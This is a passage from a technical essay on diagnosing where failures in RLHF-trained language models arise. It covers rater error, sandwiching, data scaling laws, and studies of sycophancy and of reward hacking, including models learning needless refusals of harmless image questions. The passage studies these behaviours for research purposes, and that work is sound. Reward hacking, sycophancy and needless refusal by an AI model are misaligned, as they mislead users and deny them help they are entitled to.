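An experimenter can also give the simulated rater a known bias, such as choosing the longer answer whenever two gold scores are close, and then judge the policy by the unbiased gold scores. This would show how a systematic rater error of a given size affects the trained policy, but not which systematic errors real raters make.

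### Questions with hidden answers

An experimenter can have real people rate work on tasks with known answers, such as exam questions or programs that must pass tests, without showing them the answers. Checking their ratings against the correct results then reveals even the mistakes they all share. The study of misleading answers discussed later, under better raters, uses this design.

The hidden answers help only where someone has a reliable answer key. Even then, checking only the final answers won't catch a model that gives the right answer but invents the evidence for it.

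### Sandwiching

In 2021, AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching, an experimental design that uses a task on which the model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. Non-experts try to train or steer the model without help from the experts or anything the experts have written. Once the non-experts are satisfied, the experts grade the result and compare it with a model they supervised themselves. Researchers then revise the supervision method and repeat the process.

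Comparing expert and non-expert supervision helps classify a failure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model fails on 20% of prompts when non-experts supervise it and on 8% when experts supervise it by the same method. The 12-point difference comes from the non-experts' lack of expertise. The remaining 8% needs another explanation, such as the reward model or the optimiser.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports the first experiment of this kind, run in a simplified form. Participants answered multiple-choice questions and could consult a chatbot. The questions were either from specialised exams (the MMLU benchmark) or about a 5,000-word story that participants had only five minutes to read (QuALITY).

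| Accuracy | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts or untimed readers (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The model's help closed 55% of the gap to the experts on MMLU and 63% on QuALITY. But an answer key replaced the expert graders, participants learned the correct answer after each question, and nobody trained the model on their choices. The experiment therefore measured how good such people's labels might be, but didn't test what RLHF would do with them. Bowman and colleagues excluded two of the ten participants, who had done far better unaided than the others. This was reasonable because sandwiching requires non-experts, but it made it harder to observe cases where the model's help was useless.

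Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found that on MMLU, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Some of the gain could come from participants giving their own answer when they knew it and trusting the model otherwise. This strategy works only while people know things that the model doesn't, so the result may not carry over to more capable models.

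Later work uses expert evaluators again. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), non-experts guide a model that writes software requirements, and experts judge how closely the document matches what the non-experts intended.

### Experts re-grade a sample

The easiest check on an existing RLHF dataset is to have experts relabel a random sample of the comparisons without seeing the original labels. If they disagree with 30 of 200, the raters' error rate is about 15%, give or take 5 points. The experts should also grade some of the trained policy's highest-scoring answers, because the errors the policy has learned to exploit may be rare in the original data.

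Re-grading catches only errors that experts can recognise, so it misses those they share with the raters. Some tasks are also beyond any single expert. For these, *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) offers a partial remedy by estimating accuracy from "complementary" labels, which rule out a wrong answer without identifying the right one.

### Tracing a failure to its stage

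Once experimenters have a standard of truth, they can give the same prompts to the base model, the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model and the RL-trained model. A jump in the failure rate between two of these models suggests that the training between them caused it.

If the jump comes with RLHF, the next step is to check the rater labels, reward scores and policy outputs separately. For a chatbot that invents citations, this check could use pairs of answers in which one cites a real source and the other an invented one. If raters often pick the invented source, the error starts with them. If they pick the real one but the reward model scores the invented one higher, the reward model has learned the wrong preference from good labels.

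If the raters and the reward model both get these pairs right, the experimenter can repeat the check on answers from the trained policy, which may invent sources in ways the original comparisons didn't cover. If the reward model scores these answers highly but raters reject them, collecting fresh comparisons may be enough. If raters also approve of them, and only the hidden standard shows that the sources don't exist, more labels from the same raters will reinforce the problem. The reward model may also score honest answers higher while the policy hardly ever writes one, which leaves training little to reinforce. Best-of-N sampling can test for this by showing whether a good answer appears among many samples and whether the reward model scores it highest.

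These checks identify a likely cause, which an experimenter can test by replacing one component. For example, the experimenter can retrain with the hidden standard's labels instead of the raters' labels and leave everything else unchanged. If the chatbot still invents citations, rater error wasn't the whole cause.

### An example: reward hacking in models that read images

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3-VL models of 2 to 32 billion parameters after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on 2,439 examples and again after reinforcement learning on another 649. The models were tested on 320 questions about pictures, and had to answer the harmless ones and refuse the risky ones. The hidden standard was a 235-billion-parameter model from the same family, which was given the picture, the risk label and a reference answer.

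The training rewards were automatic, so this was not RLHF in the narrow sense, as the paper acknowledges. But the experimenters knew exactly how each reward was flawed, which makes the example instructive. The crudest, the outcome-only reward, depended almost entirely on whether the model refused:

| Question | Refuses | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Risky | +3.0 | −3.0 |
| Ambiguous | +2.0 | +0.5 |

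If every question is either harmless or risky, a model that can't tell which does better by refusing whenever the chance that a question is risky is above one third. About 36% of the training questions were risky. Ignoring small adjustments for length and repetition, a model that refused everything would average +0.12, and one that answered everything −0.12. A model could therefore gain by refusing without looking at the picture.

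An answer-aware reward reduced this bias and added points for words shared with a reference answer. An evidence-aware reward also added points for naming objects in the picture and subtracted points for words found in neither the reference answer nor the object list.

The "reward hacking rate" is the share of the RL-trained model's answers that the judge classed as hacking, such as needless refusals. The judge also scored the SFT and RL answers to each question from 0 to 10. The "reward-oracle gap" is the average change in this score from SFT to RL, and the "worse rate" is the share of questions on which the score fell.

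| Reward and measure | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only: hacking rate | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| Answer-aware: hacking rate | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| Evidence-aware: hacking rate | 27.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| Answer-aware: reward-oracle gap | +0.21 | +0.48 | +0.01 | +0.22 |
| Answer-aware: worse rate | 40.0% | 35.3% | 41.7% | 26.4% |

Under the outcome-only reward, the average score fell by 0.98 at 2B and by 0.64 at 32B, where 54.9% of answers got worse. Since the starting models were the same, this suggests that the reward was a cause of the decline. The RL algorithm also mattered in a separate stress test, where the reward gave five points for one exact refusal sentence. The hacking rate was 48–53% with GRPO and 67–68% with RLOO. With DAPO, it fell from 67.2% at 2B to 45.5% at 8B.

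To separate new failures from inherited ones, the paper introduces the "newly rewarded failure rate" (NRFR). This is the hacking rate among only those questions on which the training reward scored the RL answer above the SFT answer:

$$\mathrm{NRFR} = P\big(\text{RL answer is hacking} \,\big|\, r(y_{\mathrm{RL}}) > r(y_{\mathrm{SFT}})\big)$$

In several settings NRFR was higher than the overall hacking rate, and the paper concludes that RL "actively creates" failures. That doesn't follow, because NRFR doesn't account for whether the SFT answer was already a failure. Suppose the SFT model needlessly refuses to answer 30 of 100 questions, and RL only makes those refusals shorter. The reward deducts 0.01 per word, so all 30 now score higher. If 10 good answers also score higher and nothing else changes, NRFR is 30/40, or 75%, and the overall hacking rate is 30%, even though RL has created no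 new failures.

A direct measure would count the questions on which the SFT answer passed and the RL answer failed. The fall in the average score is better evidence than NRFR that RL made the answers worse, because it compares the SFT and RL answers to each question.

With the same 2B model, replacing the outcome-only reward with the answer-aware one cut hacking from 42.6% to 25.5%. Much of the original failure was therefore tractable in this setting, but the study doesn't show whether an even better reward would remove the rest.

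### Failures that were already there

If RLHF creates a failure, the remedy has to involve the raters, the reward model or the optimisation, and training less hard against the reward should bring the failure rate back towards its level before RLHF. If the failure was already in the SFT model, less RLHF won't help, but developers can change the SFT data and keep using RLHF. An inherited failure is still a limitation of RLHF if RLHF can't remove it, which depends on whether raters notice it and mark it down. When RLHF amplifies an existing failure, developers need to ask both what causes the amplification and whether RLHF can remove the inherited failure. The covariance test in the later case study of sycophancy addresses the first question.

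Sycophancy shows how much the verdict can depend on the comparison. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open model families at each stage of training. Their preference training used DPO or a related method, and two of them, OLMo and Tülu, then went through RL with automatically checked rewards.

| Behaviour | Model | Base | SFT | Preference training | Final |
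|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Agrees with the user's opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |

Across these two tests and a third on flattering advice, preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. This is good evidence that preference training wasn't the main source of sycophancy in these models. But the sycophancy can't be clearly attributed to SFT either, because much of the SFT data was written by stronger models that had themselves been through preference training. Some of the apparent effect of SFT could therefore be an indirect effect of RLHF. Fine-tuning one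 copy of a base model on answers written by people and another on answers written by such models would help to separate the two effects.

The measured effect of a training stage also depends on which model is used as the "before" model. SFT more than doubled SmolLM3's rate of abandoning correct answers, from 24.5% to 53.4%, when compared with the model from the extra stage between pretraining and SFT. Compared with the pretrained model, whose rate was 65.9%, SFT appears to reduce it.

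Base models are especially hard to test because they often produce malformed answers. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, avoided judging free text by measuring the probabilities that models gave to lettered options. When the user objected without offering a reason or an alternative, the base models they could measure mostly kept their answers. Every post-trained model gave in more often than its base, and in the Tülu family the SFT model gave in most often. Yang, Zehr and colleagues used rebuttals that escalated to arguments and citations, which may partly explain why their base models gave in so often.

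How often a model changes its answer also depends on two quantities. Yao, Parihar and colleagues define a model's lead as the log-probability of its own answer minus that of the answer the user suggests, and the push as the amount by which the suggestion reduces this lead. The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead. In a made-up example, a push of 2.5 would erase a lead of 2 but not a lead of 6. Post-training made typical leads about 2 to 20 times larger, so a model could change its answer less often after training even if the push stayed the same.

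Average failure rates can hide changes. If the SFT and RL models each fail on 30 of 100 prompts but share only 10 of those failures, RL has fixed 20 and created 20. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, found a similar pattern across 741 checkpoints from 30 model lineages. Most lineages were already sycophantic before post-training, but post-training largely determined which questions they gave in on. For Tülu 3 8B, they predicted how strongly pressure would move the final model on each question. Adding the same measurements from its own preference-trained checkpoint removed 85% of the remaining prediction error, while adding them from a model trained differently from the same base removed 19%. Stage comparisons should therefore report the number of new, fixed and remaining failures.

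An unchanged failure rate doesn't show that the feedback is harmless. Yang, Zehr and colleagues found that, in all three of their model families, the preferred answers in the preference data activated an internal pattern associated with sycophancy more strongly than the rejected answers did. The data slightly favoured sycophancy even where the policy's measured behaviour hardly changed.

### Common faults

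The most serious fault is a judge that shares the raters' biases, because it will approve the same wrong answers and the failure will seem to have disappeared. Yao, Wang and colleagues report that adding visual evidence to the reward raised hacking on safety questions, where keyword matching checked the evidence, but lowered it from 10.0% to 8.5% on chart questions, where a large model checked it. They attribute the difference to the large model being a more reliable checker. But the task changed along with the checker, and the model that supplied the chart reward was also their evaluation judge, so the policy may partly have learned to score well with that judge. A judge from another model family, plus a human check of a random sample, would make the result more convincing.

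Human judges can have the same problem. In one of Recchia and colleagues' experiments, people researched a model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. Where the task allows it, expert graders should therefore commit to their own answer before they see the model's.

Another mistake is to use the same test to choose a fix and to measure its success. Coste and colleagues picked the KL penalty that gave each method the best final gold score, then reported those scores in their main comparison of RL runs. They also show results across a range of penalties, which reduces the concern, but a real developer has no gold score to choose with. Choosing the best result can make even a useless fix look like an improvement. If someone tries 20 useless fixes, and each measured failure rate has an independent standard error of 2.5 points, the best will on average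 look nearly 5 points better than it is. Measuring the chosen fix on a held-out test removes this bias.

Too few training runs can also mislead. Two runs that differ only in their random seed may end with different failure rates, and adding test prompts doesn't reduce this variation. If the rate varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 3 points, and each method is run twice, the difference between the two methods' average rates has a standard error of 3 points even with unlimited prompts. Coste and colleagues averaged their main RL results over three seeds but used one for the other RL figures, saying they had seen little variation.

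Yao, Wang and colleagues report no repeated runs. At 2B, the evidence-aware reward produced 2.2 points more hacking than the answer-aware one, a difference of 7 answers out of 320. The difference has the same sign at all four model sizes, so it may well be real, but any one of these comparisons alone would be weak evidence. Variation between seeds is much less likely to explain the 17-point drop from the outcome-only to the answer-aware reward, which is more than four standard errors when counting only the error from sampling questions.

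## Testing whether more preference data removes the problem

Developers often respond to a failure by collecting more comparisons, since this requires no change of method. To test whether that will be enough, an experimenter keeps the raters, the starting policy, the size of the reward model and the optimiser the same, and varies only the number of comparisons, $M$:

1. Draw datasets of increasing size, such as 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 comparisons, each containing all the smaller ones.
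2. Fit a reward model to each dataset, repeating this with several random seeds.
3. Optimise harder and harder against each reward model, measuring gold reward along the way.
4. Plot the highest gold reward reached with each reward model against $M$.

For a specific failure such as invented citations, the plot would instead show the lowest failure rate among policies that stay within the permitted loss of helpfulness.

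The third step matters because more data can change both how high gold reward rises and the distance at which it peaks. In the best-of-N formula of Gao and colleagues, $R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$, the peak height is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. (A caption in their paper gives the maximum score as $\alpha/2\beta$, but that is the distance at which it occurs.) In their formula for reinforcement learning, the peak height is $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$.

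Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small dataset gives $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$ in the best-of-N formula, and a large one gives $\alpha = 1.1$ and $\beta = 0.2$. At distance 1, the larger dataset appears to add 0.15 to gold reward. At distance 3, where the smaller dataset's policy is well past its peak, it appears to add 0.75. The difference between the two peak gold rewards is 0.51. An experimenter who used the same optimisation strength for both datasets could therefore get very different estimates of the benefit, depending on the strength chosen.

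Comparing peaks is generous to RLHF, because it shows what more data could achieve with perfect stopping.

### The original experiment

Gao and colleagues varied the number of training comparisons, up to 90,000. For reinforcement learning they used a reward model with only 12 million parameters, and for best-of-N they tried every combination of data size and reward model size. More data gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation.

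Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size predicted the labels hardly better than chance. The researchers checked whether the models had simply had too few training steps. A reward model that guesses at random has a loss of 0.693. The loss was 0.686 after one pass through 2,000 comparisons and 0.684 after four passes through the same data. One pass through 8,000 different comparisons, which takes as many steps as the four passes, lowered it to 0.655. Gold scores showed the same pattern, so the improvement came from the new comparisons rather than the extra steps. An experimenter who tested only 500, 1,000 and 2,000 comparisons in this setting might have concluded that more data wouldn't help.

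Later papers disagree about what this experiment established. *Fine-tuning Large Language Models with Limited Data* (Szep, Rueckert and colleagues, 2024) reports that performance grows logarithmically with both model size and data, and that doubling the data helps more than quadrupling the reward model's size. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) says that the experiment produced no explicit scaling law for data.

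The original text supports Aouad and colleagues. It describes approximately logarithmic trends in $\alpha$ and $\beta$ as the reward model grows, but calls the trends with data size "not as cleanly described", and it never ranks data against model size. Szep and colleagues took their ranking from a chart of peak scores, in which a reward model of 680 million parameters with 16,000 comparisons beat one of 3 billion with 8,000. The smaller model with 32,000 comparisons also beat the larger one with 16,000. Their ranking is a fair reading of those few points, but not a general rule.

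Results with human labels suggest the opposite. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), doubling the data raised the reward model's accuracy on unseen comparisons by about 1.1%, while doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8%. But the two results don't strictly contradict each other, because accuracy on ordinary comparisons is a different measure from peak gold reward.

When classifying a limitation, it matters more that preference data and reward model size both help than which helps more. If gold reward stops rising with more data, the reward model may be too small to use the data. Repeating the runs at the largest dataset sizes with a larger reward model would test this.

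Gao and colleagues also suggest why extra comparisons might help less than hoped. If a proxy reward equals the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, then choosing answers with high proxy reward partly selects for noise. If gold reward is also normally distributed and varies as much as the noise, it rises by only half a point, on average, for each extra point of proxy reward. Gold reward still doesn't fall in this case, and they attribute its eventual fall mainly to answers unlike any in the training data. For example, a reward model might learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. More comparisons of typical answers should reduce the noise, but they will seldom include the unusual answers that strong optimisation finds.

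### Training without a separate reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether overoptimisation disappears when developers train without a reward model. They used DPO and two similar methods, IPO and SLiC, to train models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, with seven settings of the KL penalty for each method. GPT-4 then judged how often the summaries beat human-written ones.

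Performance again rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. The formula Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates, though a quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well. IPO was less prone to the problem and showed little or none of it with the largest model.

In runs with a loose KL penalty, performance peaked after about a quarter of the data and then declined. Each further batch of comparisons in a single training run also moves the policy further from its starting point, so this extra optimisation could explain the entire decline. The result therefore does not show that more data makes the policy worse. Isolating the effect of data would require a separate run for each dataset size, with its own best KL penalty and stopping point. Rafailov and colleagues did not vary dataset size in this way.

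Their theoretical argument bears more directly on the value of data. The training loss depends only on the answers that appear in comparisons and can leave the policy's other behaviour undetermined. Their example has three possible answers and two contradictory comparisons, one preferring A to B and the other B to A. If the starting model treats A and B alike, the loss is as low as possible when the policy gives each half the time. It is equally low, in the limit, when the policy always gives C, which no rater has seen. Extra comparisons could rule out C, but the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length, so no dataset can cover them all. Good behaviour on the rest depends on how the model generalises.

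The experiments also give a reason to measure the policy itself when testing the effect of more data. For DPO and SLiC, the trained model's accuracy at ranking pairs of answers had little or no relation to its win rate. For IPO, the relation was weak and disappeared among models of the same size. Gao and colleagues, who studied separate reward models, had found weak evidence that those with equal validation loss withstand optimisation equally well. So a rise in accuracy like the one in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* may or may not produce a better policy.

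### A law for the number of comparisons

Aouad and colleagues set out to supply the missing law for data. Their theory begins with a large collection of possible answers whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability $p$. A learner sees the results of $M$ comparisons, between pairs that someone chose without knowing the rewards, and may then move the policy up to $K$ nats from a starting policy that knows nothing about the rewards. The average improvement in gold reward, $\Delta$, satisfies

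$$\Delta \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The proof gives two separate limits, and the smaller one applies.

The first limit comes from the KL budget. Under the starting policy, the choice of answer is unrelated to its reward, so the chosen answer's reward follows the normal distribution. Giving more probability to rare, excellent answers uses up KL. A standard inequality between KL divergence and averages shows that, for any positive number $t$,

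$$\Delta \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. This explains why gold reward at first rose with the square root of KL in Gao and colleagues' earlier measurements.

The second limit comes from the data. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt. The learner has no information about any other answer, so picking one gives only an average result in expectation. The learner can therefore do no better than the best of the roughly $2pM$ relevant answers. The best of many normal draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. On average, it lies 1.5 standard deviations above the mean with 10 draws, 2.5 with 100, 3.2 with 1,000 and 4.9 with a million.

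Neither argument involves a reward model, so within this theory the bound applies to every way of learning from such comparisons, including DPO. It holds even if the raters never make a mistake.

Aouad and colleagues construct an example in which a learner gets close to the bound. Someone selects about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers and has raters compare every pair, which takes at most $M$ comparisons and gives a complete ranking. The policy then draws about $e^K$ of the relevant answers, or all of them if there are fewer, and returns the highest-ranked one. The logarithm of $\sqrt{2M}$ is half that of $2M$, so for large $M$ and $K$ the gain falls short of the upper bound by a factor of at most about $\sqrt{2}$. With noisy raters, the policy ranks answers by the share of comparisons they win, and the errors average out as the number of comparisons grows. Up to a constant factor, the achievable gain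 therefore scales as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$.

Suppose an experimenter fixes the KL budget at 5 nats and one answer in a hundred is relevant to a typical prompt. The upper bound then stops rising at about 7,400 comparisons. A flat curve beyond that point would be due to the fixed budget, but the experimenter could mistake it for a limit of the data.

Like the theorem of Marklund and colleagues, the theory assumes, questionably, that the rewards of different answers are independent. It also doesn't explain why gold reward falls after its peak. The proxy in the proof gives an average score to any answer it has no information about, so optimising harder never lowers gold reward. A real reward model will score some unfamiliar answers too high.

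### How well the law fits

The experiment tests whether the data follow the predicted shape even though the prediction's premises don't hold. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold scores and the preference labels. The proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The researchers took 1,000 prompts from a public chatbot-comparison site, generated 600 answers to each with a 4-billion-parameter model, and paired the answers into 300 comparisons per prompt.

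The researchers varied the dataset size from 600 to 300,000 comparisons and trained ten proxies in each setting. They then generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and found the value of N at which best-of-N sampling gave the highest gold reward. They also used exponential tilting, which gives more weight to answers with higher proxy reward, to approximate ideal reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

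For each setting, the researchers fitted curves of the form $a + b f(M)$ to the peak gains. Some of the results, as the share of variation that each curve explains ($R^2$), were:

| Proxy | Labels | Method | $\sqrt{\log M}$ | $\log M$ | $\sqrt{M}$ | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Clean | Best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | Best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
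| 1.7B | Noisy | Best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B | Clean | Tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The evidence that growth is roughly logarithmic is strong, because gains proportional to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$ fit much worse in every setting. The evidence for $\sqrt{\log M}$ over $\log M$ is weaker. With the 0.6B proxy, statistical tests don't distinguish the two, and with noisy labels $\log M$ fits slightly better. With clean labels and the two larger proxies, the tests favour $\sqrt{\log M}$.

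These two curves are hard to tell apart. If both pass through the same points at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, they never differ by more than about 4% of the total rise between those points.

In the noisy condition, the researchers drew each label at random from the Bradley-Terry probabilities, which reversed 33.6% of the labels. The trend remained but was less regular. The abstract's range of 97–99% for $R^2$ covers only the clean labels. This result is encouraging for developers with inconsistent raters. However, Bradley-Terry noise mostly reverses choices between answers of similar quality, where a mistake matters little, and the experiment included no systematic rater errors.

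The result is also limited because the experiment added prompts and comparisons together, with 300 comparisons for every prompt. The smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. A dataset with one comparison for each of 300,000 prompts might give a different curve.

The good fit casts some doubt on the threshold at 2,000 comparisons, because about three of the ten datasets were no larger than that, and a flat stretch there would have made the fit poor. The threshold may have been specific to the older models that Gao and colleagues used.

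Aouad and colleagues leave two tests to future work. One is to use comparisons made by people. The other is to train a policy, because best-of-N and tilting only select among answers the starting model already produces.

### When there is no ceiling and no affordable way up

Ignoring constants, the law implies that increasing the gain by about 41% (a factor of $\sqrt{2}$) requires squaring the number of comparisons. The table assumes that each comparison takes a rater one minute and that a working year is 2,000 hours.

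| Comparisons | Gain relative to 1,000 comparisons | Rater time |
|---|---|---|
| A thousand | 1.00 | About 17 hours |
| A million | 1.41 | About 8 working years |
| A billion | 1.73 | About 8,000 working years |
| A trillion | 2.00 | About 8 million working years |

Increasing the number of comparisons from a thousand to a million raises the gain by 41%, and a large company could afford to collect that many. Raising the gain by another 41% takes a trillion comparisons, which nobody could collect. If the gain grows as $\log M$ instead, each of these two steps doubles it, but the second still requires a trillion comparisons.

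This makes the limitation hard to classify. Under the law, gold reward has no ceiling, so the limitation would count as tractable by the data signature. But a developer who already has a million comparisons will gain very little from collecting more, just as if there were a ceiling. The curve can also appear to level off, because going from 300,000 to 600,000 comparisons raises the predicted gain by only 2.7%, which variation between training runs could easily hide. An experimenter might then wrongly report that the failure rate has a floor, as in the floor model.

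Here too, setting a tolerance makes the question answerable. Suppose a developer with 10,000 comparisons needs a gain 20% larger than the present one. Under the law, that would take about 575,000 comparisons, so the problem is tractable with a moderate budget. A 50% larger gain would take a billion comparisons, and doubling the gain would take ten million billion. In those cases the developer needs something other than more comparisons of the same kind. That doesn't make the limitation fundamental, because the developer could use better raters or collect comparisons over several rounds and still be doing RLHF. The theorem assumes that nobody uses earlier results to choose pairs, so it doesn't rule out faster progress from doing so.

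The constants can change these figures a lot. If only one answer in a hundred is relevant to a prompt, the gain depends on $\log(pM)$ with $p = 0.01$, and going from a thousand to a million comparisons doubles it instead of raising it by 41%. The experimenter should therefore fit the whole curve, including $a$ and $b$, before estimating how much data would be enough.

The slow growth also depends on gold reward being normally distributed, with answers becoming rare very quickly as they get better. If gold reward had a strict maximum, the gain would eventually level off. If excellent answers were more common, as in an exponential distribution, the gain would grow with $\log M$. Aouad and colleagues examined the gold scores for four prompts and found that all four distributions were somewhat skewed towards low scores, so the normal distribution is only an approximation.

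More importantly, the law describes the search for ever better answers, but removing a failure may not require an exceptional answer. Suppose a chatbot invents citations in half its answers. The other half are already good enough in this respect, so the reward model only has to distinguish them from the rest. The number of comparisons needed for that depends on how easily it can learn to tell real sources from invented ones, and a law for average gold reward doesn't measure this. A developer concerned about a particular failure should therefore measure its rate directly as the amount of preference data grows.

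### Adding prompts instead of comparisons

"More data" can also mean more prompts for the reinforcement learning stage, with no new human judgements. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried this at ByteDance in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They added five million prompts to the original one million and found no improvement. Test scores peaked after about 3,500 training steps and then slowly declined.

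To find out why, the researchers looked at the rewards on the new prompts. For most kinds of task, a reward model compared the policy's answer with a reference answer and scored it between 0 and 1, where 0.5 meant equal quality. About 90% of the new prompts scored above 0.5, even though the reference answers had been chosen for their quality. When the researchers read the highest-scoring answers, they found that many were worse than the references and had earned their scores through reward hacking. Hacking was more frequent and more severe at higher scores.

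They then kept only the 10% of prompts with the lowest scores and concentrated on coding and mathematics early in training. Together these changes raised the larger model's overall score in human evaluations from 64.4 to 67.6. But performance fell when they increased the share of new prompts from 10% to 20% or 50%.

Shen and colleagues conclude that good prompts are scarce, but their earlier finding suggests another explanation. They had started with the lowest-scoring prompts, so using a larger share of the prompts would add higher-scoring ones, on which the policy was more likely to be exploiting the reward model. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. Replacing the extra prompts with an equal number of new low-scoring ones would help distinguish them. If reward hacking was the cause, performance should not drop with the new prompts.

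The type of reward also affected how long training kept improving test scores. Scores improved throughout training on tasks where a program checked the answer. They improved until about step 2,800 when the reward model compared answers with known correct solutions, but began to decline after about step 2,100 when its only reference was chosen from the model's own samples. This fits the view that additional prompts gave the policy more opportunities to exploit a flawed reward.

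The reward model received no additional comparisons, so the study is weak evidence against the claim that more preference data can remove a failure. A direct test would collect human comparisons of the policy's answers to the new prompts, retrain the reward model on those comparisons, and check whether the hacked answers still score highly.

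## Testing whether better raters remove the problem

Collecting more comparisons can't correct a mistake that most raters make. Majority voting reduces careless errors, but it can make a shared mistake more common. If 11 people each independently pick the wrong answer 30% of the time, the majority is wrong only about 8% of the time. Now suppose the worse answer contains a convincing but invented statistic, so each person has a 60% chance of picking that answer. The majority of 11 is then wrong about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time.

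The average error rate can't distinguish these situations. If half the pairs contain the trap and raters never err on the other half, the average rater is wrong 30% of the time, just as in the careless case. But a majority vote of 11 raters is wrong on about 38% of pairs, compared with 8% in the careless case. Experimenters can find out how much of the error is shared by having several people judge each pair and seeing how much voting helps.

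*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025) provides data for this check. Researchers at Google DeepMind asked crowd workers to research 1,918 sentences written by the Gemini chatbot and decide whether each was accurate. Individual ratings were wrong 24.9% of the time. If errors were independent, a majority of five such raters would be wrong about 10% of the time. The actual majority, from an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, was wrong 19.4% of the time. Some sentences had fewer ratings, which explains part of the gap but probably not all of it, so the raters likely shared many of their errors.

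Raters can make the same errors for ordinary reasons. Casper and colleagues mention common misconceptions, false memories, and instructions that lead raters to prefer evasive answers. They also note that people increasingly use chatbots to do this kind of paid work. If several raters consult the same chatbot, they will share its mistakes.

### A value that raters overlook

An example from Casper and colleagues shows how a shared oversight can reverse what a reward model learns. Raters always recognise that option A is worth 1. Option B is worth 10, but raters recognise this only 40% of the time and otherwise judge it worthless. They therefore choose A in 60% of comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward model learns

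$$r(B) - r(A) = \log\frac{0.4}{0.6} \approx -0.41,$$

so it ranks the much better option lower. A million more comparisons would only make the estimate of −0.41 more precise. Taking the majority of 11 raters would make the error worse, because the majority would choose A about 75% of the time and the difference would grow to about −1.1.

More careful raters would fix the problem. If they noticed B's value 60% of the time, the difference would become +0.41 and the ranking would be correct. The ranking reverses between 45% and 55%, so raising the rate from 20% to 45% would still leave the wrong option on top. An experimenter who tested only a small improvement in care might conclude that better raters don't help.

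Casper and colleagues use this example to illustrate the tradeoff between rich and efficient feedback, which they call a fundamental problem. But more careful raters would fix this particular failure within RLHF, and so would asking for scores instead of choices, since B's scores would average 4 and A's would average 1. Scores have their own drawbacks, as Casper and colleagues note, because people often calibrate them poorly and different raters use the scale differently.

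### Changing one thing about the raters

To test whether better raters remove a failure, an experimenter keeps the prompts, the number of comparisons, the starting policy and the training method fixed:

1. Choose a task with correct answers that the raters can't see.
2. Assign raters at random to groups that differ in one respect, such as time per answer, pay, tools or AI assistance. For expertise, recruit separate groups and give them identical conditions.
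3. Have every group judge the same answers.
4. Fit a reward model to each group's judgements and train a policy against it, with the same KL budget each time.
5. Have new raters from every group judge the answers of every trained policy, without knowing which policy wrote them.

The main outcome is how often raters approve wrong answers, or the false positive rate:

$$\mathrm{FPR} = P(\text{rater approves} \mid \text{answer is wrong})$$

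The experimenter measures it before and after RLHF. The policy's accuracy against the hidden answers also matters, because a policy that is rarely wrong does little harm even if its few errors are convincing.

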